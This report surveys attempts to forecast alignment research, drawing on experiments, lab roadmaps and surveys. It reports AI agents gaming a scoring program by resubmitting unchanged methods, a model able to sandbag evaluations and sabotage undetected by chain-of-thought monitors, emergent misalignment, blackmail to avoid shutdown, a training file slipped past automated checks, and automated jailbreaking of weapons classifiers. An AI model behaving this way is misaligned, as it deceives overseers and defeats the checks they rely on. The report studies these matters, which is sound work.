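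The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, give or take about ten points. The other models, including several that are very good at agentic work, scored close to chance. Fable 5 did better with more time to reason, and scored 48% at its lowest setting. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models' explanations suggest that this was because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told not to do.

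These figures measure agreement, not whether the research succeeded. The human estimate would still be 77% if every preferred proposal failed and every rejected one worked. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, individual experts agreed with the majority on three-quarters of their votes, but the majority was right about half the time. A model that scored 100% on TASTE could replace a safety researcher's opinion, but we would still need to know how good those opinions are.

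Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle many of those. A further 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree in this way.

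### Guessing the missing experiments

Researchers can also check predictions against published papers. In a 2026 experiment, seven AI models received the main finding of an alignment paper without its follow-up experiments, and proposed up to 64 experiments that might have come next. An AI judge compared the proposals with the paper's actual follow-up experiments. The researchers repeated this several times for each of four papers.

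The models between them found all 8 hidden experiments for a paper on teaching a model its intended values through documents that describe them, 10 of 12 for a paper on whether models notice that someone else has written part of their answer, and 7 of 9 for a paper on how texts about AI in the training data affect a model's alignment. They found only 2 of 7 for the last paper, which showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples can look safe until a question resembles the harmful ones. All five missed experiments tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it won't learn to do so unprompted. Even when the experimenters revealed one of those five, the models usually failed to find the others.

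Results differed more between papers than between models, which suggests that some lines of research are more predictable than others. The obvious next step is often to vary the amount of data or repeat the test on another model. Connecting the finding to a separate technique is much harder to foresee. But four papers are too few to show how common either kind is. Also, a model could get no credit for a good experiment that the researchers hadn't thought of.

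The judge also ignored predicted results, so a proposal counted as a match even if the model expected the opposite of what the experiment showed. The test therefore measures whether models can anticipate what researchers will try. Forecasting whether a method will work also requires predicting the result.

A reader found a mistake in the check for memorisation. The experimenters had asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and excluded two models from one paper's totals because they answered yes. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released in October 2025, about two months before the paper, so it could not have memorised it. The experimenters agreed and said the models' answers were probably false. They then asked the models to name the papers' authors, and the correct guesses were mostly of a well-known team or common surnames. The reader suggested asking for details of the findings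 instead. He didn't think any model had memorised the papers, and was more worried about the small number of papers and runs.

### When trying is cheaper than predicting

If a test is quick and cheap, researchers can run it instead of forecasting the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments. The agents worked on ten failures that already have public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and hallucination.

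For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. If *b* is the original model's score, *s* is the new score and a perfect score is 1, the method closes a fraction

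(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the gap. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero. The team also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They improved behaviour in nearly every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries over several turns to provoke another into misbehaving.

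To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each one, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

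Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each trial. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, random variation in the scoring would put the top one about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Some agents tried to exploit this variation. The team detected 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and money, might also have had better ideas.

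In a second comparison, more relevant to prediction, the team ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. So for these failures, an experienced person's view about where to start made no measurable difference to the result.

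That doesn't show human ideas are useless. Both groups of agents read the same literature, most of which people wrote, and agents that started from a human idea could abandon it after a fair try. People also chose the failures and the benchmarks. The agents' own ideas were rather uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team made two extra agents propose only novel methods, the resulting model did much better in the Petri audit on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. A researcher with an unfamiliar idea might still add something that this kind of search would miss.

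Forecasts are less valuable when a team can easily run many trials. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one idea in twenty works and a forecaster can pick ideas that work twice as often. If the team can run 50 trials, her help raises its chance of at least one success from 92% to more than 99%, a gain of about 7 points. If each trial takes a month and the team has a year, her help raises that chance from 46% to 72%, a gain of 26 points.

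Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to move towards the second case. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days on a task, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They propose extending Wen and colleagues' work to build "research outcome forecasters", which would help researchers choose the most promising experiments, decide when to stop one early, and identify short tests that predict the results of long ones.

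But such a forecaster needs training examples. Thousands of half-hour trials would provide plenty, but it might learn little from them about experiments that last for weeks. People most want to predict these long experiments, but they are expensive, so there are few past examples. A sensible first test would be to train a forecaster on short trials and see whether it ranks the few completed long experiments better than the short benchmark scores do.

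Neither approach helps much where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues about hard-to-supervise tasks, and they deliberately leave out scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge.

### A result that researchers did not expect

Some important alignment results answer questions that nobody had asked. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The training data never mentioned AI, ethics or harm. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to write that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

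Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers could have predicted the finding. Owain Evans, a member of the team, described the survey in a post that Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes. Researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones unlabeled among other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the finding.

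Hiding the real results among others was a good precaution, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw something coming. One reader of the paper said the result was surprising but seemed obvious in hindsight. Another had suspected that malice might spread from one task to others, but hadn't expected Nazi sympathies. However, survey respondents rated surprise rather than probability, so their answers can't be given a Brier score. Someone who gave the result a 10% chance and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance might both have called it very surprising.

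The team did not predict the result either. According to a co-author's account, *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, the experiment was a low priority left over from an earlier paper, and was meant to test whether a model trained to write insecure code knows that it does so. OpenAI's automated checks had rejected the training file, and the co-author got it through by removing the most suspicious examples. If the checks had been stricter, the file might have been too small to show the effect, which is very weak with 2,000 examples. He then asked the model how aligned it was with human values, for reasons he can't recall, and was surprised when it rated itself low. A colleague suggested checking whether it was really misaligned. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but eventually gave a hostile answer when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AI.

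The published version of that last question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, and could then reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Even someone who guessed that the effect existed would have found its size hard to forecast. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, compared with 20% on the selected questions. A forecast of 6% would have been right or far too low, depending on which set was used to score it. The effect also depended on details that might seem unimportant. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same code produced no misalignment in the main tests.

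A forecasting contest held in 2024 would almost certainly have had no question about emergent misalignment, because the question writers would have had to think of it first. Betley and colleagues could ask about it in their survey only because they had already found it. To address this problem, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new or rare failures. It would practice on past generations of AI systems, using what was known about one generation to predict the failures that appeared in the next. Emergent misalignment would be a natural test case, but only for a forecaster whose training data ended before February 2025, since later data may include the finding.

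## Announced targets and research programmes compared with what happened

People who run alignment research know more about their own work than outside forecasters do, so their public targets are another test of whether anyone can predict progress. The cases below are claims laboratories and researchers have made since 2021 about well-known alignment problems. Each is documented well enough to compare with what followed.

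These cases are useful for learning why people miss targets, but they can't yield a success rate. Nobody has a complete list of the targets that alignment researchers have announced, and people remember bold claims by famous laboratories better than modest ones. A company can also improve its record by announcing goals it has nearly reached. Three of the cases rely heavily on Anthropic's research, so those three aren't independent of one another. Some deadlines also haven't passed yet.

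### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team to work out how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at scale with a great deal of computing power. AI systems would help people evaluate its work during training. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the automated researcher's internal activity. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that its tests caught the worst cases.

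A footnote defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced "the machine learning and safety community". It did not specify how much of that community OpenAI had to convince, or how to determine whether it had. Leike seems to have had a nearer target in mind. In an interview soon after the announcement, he said that perhaps nobody alive today could solve the alignment of a vastly smarter system, and that the problem people really needed to solve was how to align the next generation of models. A team could align those models without meeting the standard in the footnote.

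Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote at the time that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would be only 2% of the total if the company's supply later grew tenfold.

So nobody found out whether the research plan could have worked in the time allowed. Similar research has continued elsewhere, including Chen and colleagues' work on automated researchers for failures that already have benchmarks. The original deadline is July 2027, and Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that OpenAI will announce success by then.

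Anyone judging the plan in 2023 had to predict what would happen at the company as well as in the research. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 25% chance each year of losing its leaders or its funding. Its chance of lasting four years is then about 32%. If it has a 50% chance of success given all four years, its overall chance of success is about 16%.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, has worked for nearly five years on one hard problem, how to get a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem in December 2021, using the example of a diamond in a vault whose cameras can be tampered with. ARC now hopes to make progress through what it calls heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. In the vault example,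 the model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief leaves a fake picture in front of the camera, the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. A good explanation of the usual case would not cover the new one, and that mismatch could set off an alarm even if no person understood the explanation.

Since no accepted measure covers the general problem, outsiders depend mostly on what researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report. One of them wrote on ARC's website that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director calls the agenda an "ambitious bet" and is "excited about our chances". Both descriptions would fit a 5% or a 50% chance of success, so no outcome could show that they were wrong.

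David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts about obstacles to this approach. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* described one of them. An explanation of limited size has to leave out most of what a large network does, and one that concentrates on performance could leave out scheming, which may not affect performance. ARC needs a method that reliably explains scheming without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance, and the participant did not see how to get one.

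A researcher who had returned to ARC said it had "much clearer answers" to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, but wasn't sure that critics would find them comforting. This is some evidence of progress, but a theory can become much clearer without getting close to a working method. A forecaster would need examples of the method working on real networks to tell the difference.

### "The Plan" and its yearly updates

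The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave odds and dates, so his programme is easier to assess. In *The Plan* (2021), he argued that researchers were fundamentally confused about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals and a picture of the world. He proposed to resolve that confusion and then build an AI system that correctly learns human values. He gave this a better-than-even chance of working in time, and guessed that artificial general intelligence was 10 to 15 years away.

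Much of his optimism depended on his prediction that alignment would have a paradigm within about five years. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding "natural abstractions" ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that almost any observer would find useful. Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time the only facts that help anyone, even a superintelligence, predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. If neural networks learn natural abstractions, researchers who could recognise them might find familiar concepts inside a model.

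A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth reported that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, but a narrower experiment on an image generator had worked well. He had also spent more time than he expected on conferences and on training new researchers. Theory was moving faster than he had predicted and practice slightly slower. He acknowledged that this could mean the theory was losing touch with reality.

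He was still a little more optimistic than before. He said his private estimate in 2021 had been eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. He thought progress was on schedule, and gave a 40% chance that within one to two years alignment researchers would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and his collaborator had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory. It didn't work well, they learned very little from it, and they came to see the project as a major mistake. If his loss of hope means that the field did not converge, his 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

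On Wentworth's private schedule, the core concepts should have been in place by about the end of 2024, although he expected some overlap between theory and practice. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes one important advance, called natural latents. These are information that many parts of a system carry redundantly and that accounts for how those parts are related. In the gas, for example, any of many small regions is enough to estimate roughly the same energy. But Wentworth was still looking for the next "foothold" and called the search "wide open, very exploratory". One commenter thought the progress fell well short of Wentworth's stated beliefs about how close he was. A year earlier, Wentworth had written that two people had already achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020.

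In 2022 he also stopped treating human values as the only target and began to seriously consider alternatives such as corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) changed the second step to looking through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and then directing the system towards it. This made the plan more flexible but harder to score, because success no longer meant achieving the original aim.

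### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also began as a response to a theoretical difficulty, but researchers could test them on working models much sooner. Single neurons mixed concepts together, which held up Anthropic's researchers for a while. Amodei says that they and others then borrowed the technique from signal processing and found much cleaner concepts, such as "genres of music that express discontent".

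Researchers could also use the features to change what a model did. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Results like this encouraged the hope that researchers could list a model's concepts, find the dangerous ones and control them, though this hope came with no deadline or target score.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority. One test was whether they could help detect harmful requests. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity directly did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. This was a fair test of practical value, but it favoured the classifier because people had already chosen what to look for and supplied examples. A sparse autoencoder might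 reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

Interpretability teams then went in different directions. DeepMind's team turned to problems directly relevant to safety and became willing to use whichever method worked best, however simple. It set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). At OpenAI, Gao's team trained new models to be easier to understand. Anthropic moved from studying single features to studying the circuits that connect them. For example, when a user asked one model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could follow the model's steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

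Amodei published his optimistic essay about a month after DeepMind's announcement, so experts with much the same evidence were drawing very different conclusions. Because the teams can switch tools, predictions about interpretability as a whole can hold even if predictions about sparse autoencoders fail.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic published a set of safety goals, most of them with target dates and several with a stated level of confidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the goals as non-binding. Anthropic introduced them in the same revision of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

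Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the current goals and every change to them, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. By 19 October 2026, the company had closed these goals.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
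| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure workplace would need | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for AI policy | 1 July 2026 | None given | Complete as of 8 July |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Built |
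| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October |

Most of these goals were jobs a company can finish by assigning enough people to them, so they provide little evidence about research. The jailbreak goal is the best exception. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal system that could match all of them combined. It warned in February that this was "a research problem and progress may be hard to predict", and then finished almost three months early.

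To check the result, Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions from its contests for outsiders, each against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while people took weeks or months. However, the original goal had also mentioned chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success. Finding jailbreaks faster should help developers test their defences, but it doesn't by itself prevent jailbreaks.

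The only goal listed under alignment concerned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. The company planned to check a sample of training data against the constitution, use interpretability in its assessments of each model, and thoroughly test its own arguments that a model was safe, probably by seeing whether the assessments could catch deliberately misaligned models.

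Anthropic reported that it assessed its models and kept the constitution up to date, but did less testing than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal eighteen days after the target date, saying it wanted to think about which goals are most effective for alignment. The only dated alignment target left in the Roadmap was a promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. The next deadline, 15 December 2026, is for a policy proposal on outside evaluators.

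Both high-confidence goals succeeded, while the two that included moderate-confidence research had mixed results. A calibrated forecaster would expect this pattern, but four goals are far too few to test calibration. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

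### Amodei's goal for 2027

Under the Roadmap, interpretability only had to add "meaningful signal" to what Anthropic learns from a model's behaviour. The company's earlier goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, was far more ambitious. When Amodei announced that goal in April 2025, he felt researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He hoped they could eventually scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and many other problems.

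He himself bet that reliable diagnosis would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, which was at least three years later than the company's goal. The goal was probably earlier because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he wanted the tools to be ready. If so, the deadline was based on when people would need the tools and was not a prediction that they would have them by then.

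The best evidence in favour is that Anthropic now uses interpretability regularly. It reported in October 2026 that evidence from interpretability appears in all its recent system cards, which describe the testing of new models. This is a change from 2025, when Amodei said Anthropic had begun to experiment with such uses.

However, Anthropic was only moderately confident in 2026 that it could meet the Roadmap's weaker standard. It warned that it might not have enough time to apply interpretability to a new model before release. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued against that view soon after Amodei's essay appeared. In late 2025, existing techniques still scored zero on Gao's strictest tests.

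Anthropic's updates don't report what share of problems its tools detect, and that share would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help. Suppose interpretability finds 30 problems in a model, behavioural tests find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Interpretability has then found half of the problems that behavioural tests caught. If the two methods work independently, it has probably found about half of all the problems, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. But a problem hidden from one method may also be hidden from the other, in which case the true total would be higher.

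Interpretability helps find problems, but there is no good evidence that it finds most of them. Anthropic will probably miss its goal whether "by 2027" means the start of the year, three months away, or the end, fifteen months away.

### A fall in monitorability

An alignment property can also get worse. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that leads to their answer, which developers can read for signs of misbehaviour. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

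OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. They found no evidence that it was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

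OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Each finding makes the other harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor flags 80 of them, while a newer model is flagged in 40 tasks. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, the newer model misbehaved in 50 tasks, half as many as the older one. If the monitor now catches 50%, the newer model misbehaved in 80 tasks, a much smaller improvement. A forecaster could therefore predict the number of flags correctly and still be badly wrong about how often the model misbehaved.

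The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to help create an industry standard for monitorability.

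The 2025 paper's warning that monitorability is fragile shows that researchers anticipated this kind of setback, but they didn't predict when it would happen. To do so, they would have had to predict how companies would design and train their next models. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core goal" of its research, but competition or the search for efficiency could lead it or another company to build models that are harder to monitor.

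### Checkable claims and reasons for misses

Outsiders could most easily check claims with a date and a concrete product, such as Wentworth's algorithms or Anthropic's jailbreak finder. There was no agreed test for Superalignment's goal or ARC's hopes. This fits the expectation that organisations will meet specific targets more often than promises to solve a problem, but the comparison isn't fair. Anthropic chose its closed goals knowing what it was already working on, and their deadlines were less than a year away. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve.

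Most of the revisions were public. Wentworth explained his mistakes every year, and Anthropic published its reasons for moving or retiring a goal. The least visible revision may be Anthropic's change from detecting "most model problems" to adding "meaningful signal". Anthropic set the weaker standard in its Roadmap without mentioning the stronger one, though it may have intended to pursue both. It also gave its output-verification project a broader name when it declared the prototype complete. Small changes like these are easy to miss without the original wording, which Anthropic's archive preserves.

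Staffing and priorities ended Superalignment before anyone could judge the science. Anthropic's delay in planning a more secure workplace also came from priorities, since it moved people to other security work. The image editor was a clearer scientific failure, because Wentworth and his collaborator did the work and the theory didn't produce a useful tool. He missed his target for algorithms partly because one experiment failed and partly because he spent much of his time on other things.

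A forecaster can allow for this by estimating both the chance that a team will keep working on a problem until the deadline and the chance that it will succeed if it does. The two aren't independent, because disappointing results can change a team's priorities, as they did when DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. When a company retires a research goal and gives only a general reason, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the research failed or priorities changed for some other reason.

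## Surveys of researchers and the dispute between laboratories and campaign groups

Researchers can be franker in a survey, especially an anonymous one, than an organisation can be when it promises something publicly. Since 2022 several groups have surveyed people who work on alignment, but they have rarely asked when a particular sub-problem will be solved.

### Surveys from 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety. They used a whiteboard to show when they expected AGI, and then when they expected alignment to be solved. Very few had ever worked out a date for the second. Those who gave one ended up at 2037.

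A write-up of the meeting treated 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. Comparing this curve with Metaculus's forecast for weak AGI gave a 59% chance that alignment would be solved first. The write-up presented this as an optimistic illustration, but the curve also implies a 7% chance that alignment had already been solved before the meeting. The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, which one reader thought very unlikely. Metaculus's question about the control problem had stood at only 10% that April.

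AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran a much larger survey in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. Most were under 30, and about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, followed by practical methods such as training deception out of models. They were less keen on getting AI to do the research, and least keen on theory.

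Respondents also predicted each other's views, rating statements of the form "I think X" and later "I think the community believes X". Their predictions of which research directions colleagues found promising were very accurate. But they wrongly expected most colleagues to predict AGI within five years and to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible. One possible reason is that anyone can see which directions attract papers and jobs, while people's private timelines are harder to observe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They misjudged their own community's priorities, expecting it to rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 when it actually gave 3.84.

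Berg and colleagues call the alignment researchers "well-calibrated", but they compared opinions with predictions of opinions. Later events fit the researchers' ranking only partly. Within a year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used AI agents to reduce ten measured failures, although respondents had ranked that kind of approach fairly low. Neither result proves the ranking wrong, because "promising" had no deadline or resolution criterion. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. They have a stake in this explanation, since their company pursues neglected approaches. If they are right, a direction's popularity is better evidence of how measurable it is than of how much it will help.

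*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came closer than any other survey to asking for forecasts about individual parts of the field. It invited 515 researchers to rate any of 105 research areas they knew well, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

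| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 or 8 |
| Understanding how language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 or 4 |
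| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (a form of scalable oversight) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

Respondents expected faster progress on detecting and monitoring failures than on eliciting latent knowledge, which is consistent with Carlsmith's argument about feedback. But the largest gap between importance and tractability was for access control, an engineering problem, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A low tractability score can therefore mean that an area needs more than $10 million, even if people know what to do.

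Each area had very few raters. The top-ranked area, forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow, had three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one had been a 4, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly people who had written key papers in each area, so many respondents may have rated their own specialty, which could explain why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The two-year window closes in early 2027, but nobody will be able to score the answers, because respondents judged what extra money would achieve and gave answers such as "agree" rather than probabilities.

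In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a survey about priorities. Only 15% listed technical AI safety research when choosing up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy were among the leaders. Respondents also leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. They may have thought that alignment was going well, lost hope in technical work, or believed it already had enough money. In their own memos, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether automated alignment research was a strategy or just a hope. Attendance was also selective, and one critic guessed that the groups the summit drew on represented perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks.

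In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put a list of disputed claims to 14 alignment researchers and to forum readers in July. A report comparing the two groups was to follow. One claim was that safety benchmarks will become useless as evidence of how models behave outside tests. One reader said he might strongly agree or strongly disagree, depending on whether this meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks. Another changed an answer considerably after a comment showed that the question meant something different from what they had assumed.

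### What opinions can predict

Surveys are most useful for predicting where researchers will work. If most respondents prefer interpretability, that field will probably attract more people, and a forecaster can expect more papers and perhaps better scores on interpretability metrics. Repeated surveys of the same people could also show whether new results are changing their minds.

Surveys of researchers are much weaker evidence about which methods will succeed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the majority view of experts was no better than chance at picking the winner of a comparison. Larger samples help only to a limited extent, because people who read the same forum tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 125 answers is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones.

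The reasons people give are often more informative than their ratings, because they include checkable claims about what current models do and what later ones will do.

### Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard it might be to align advanced AI. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably align such systems, and safety researchers' job is to show this and raise the alarm. The company did not claim to know which was true, and its senior researchers still differ in what they emphasize.

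Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the resulting models lied and cheated on programming tests. He says an internal memo he wrote about this "didn't age well".

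Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, which work much like the Petri audit in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike doubts that the models improved only by learning to recognise the tests. His team removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of evaluations, and the model ended up less aware of them and less misaligned. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

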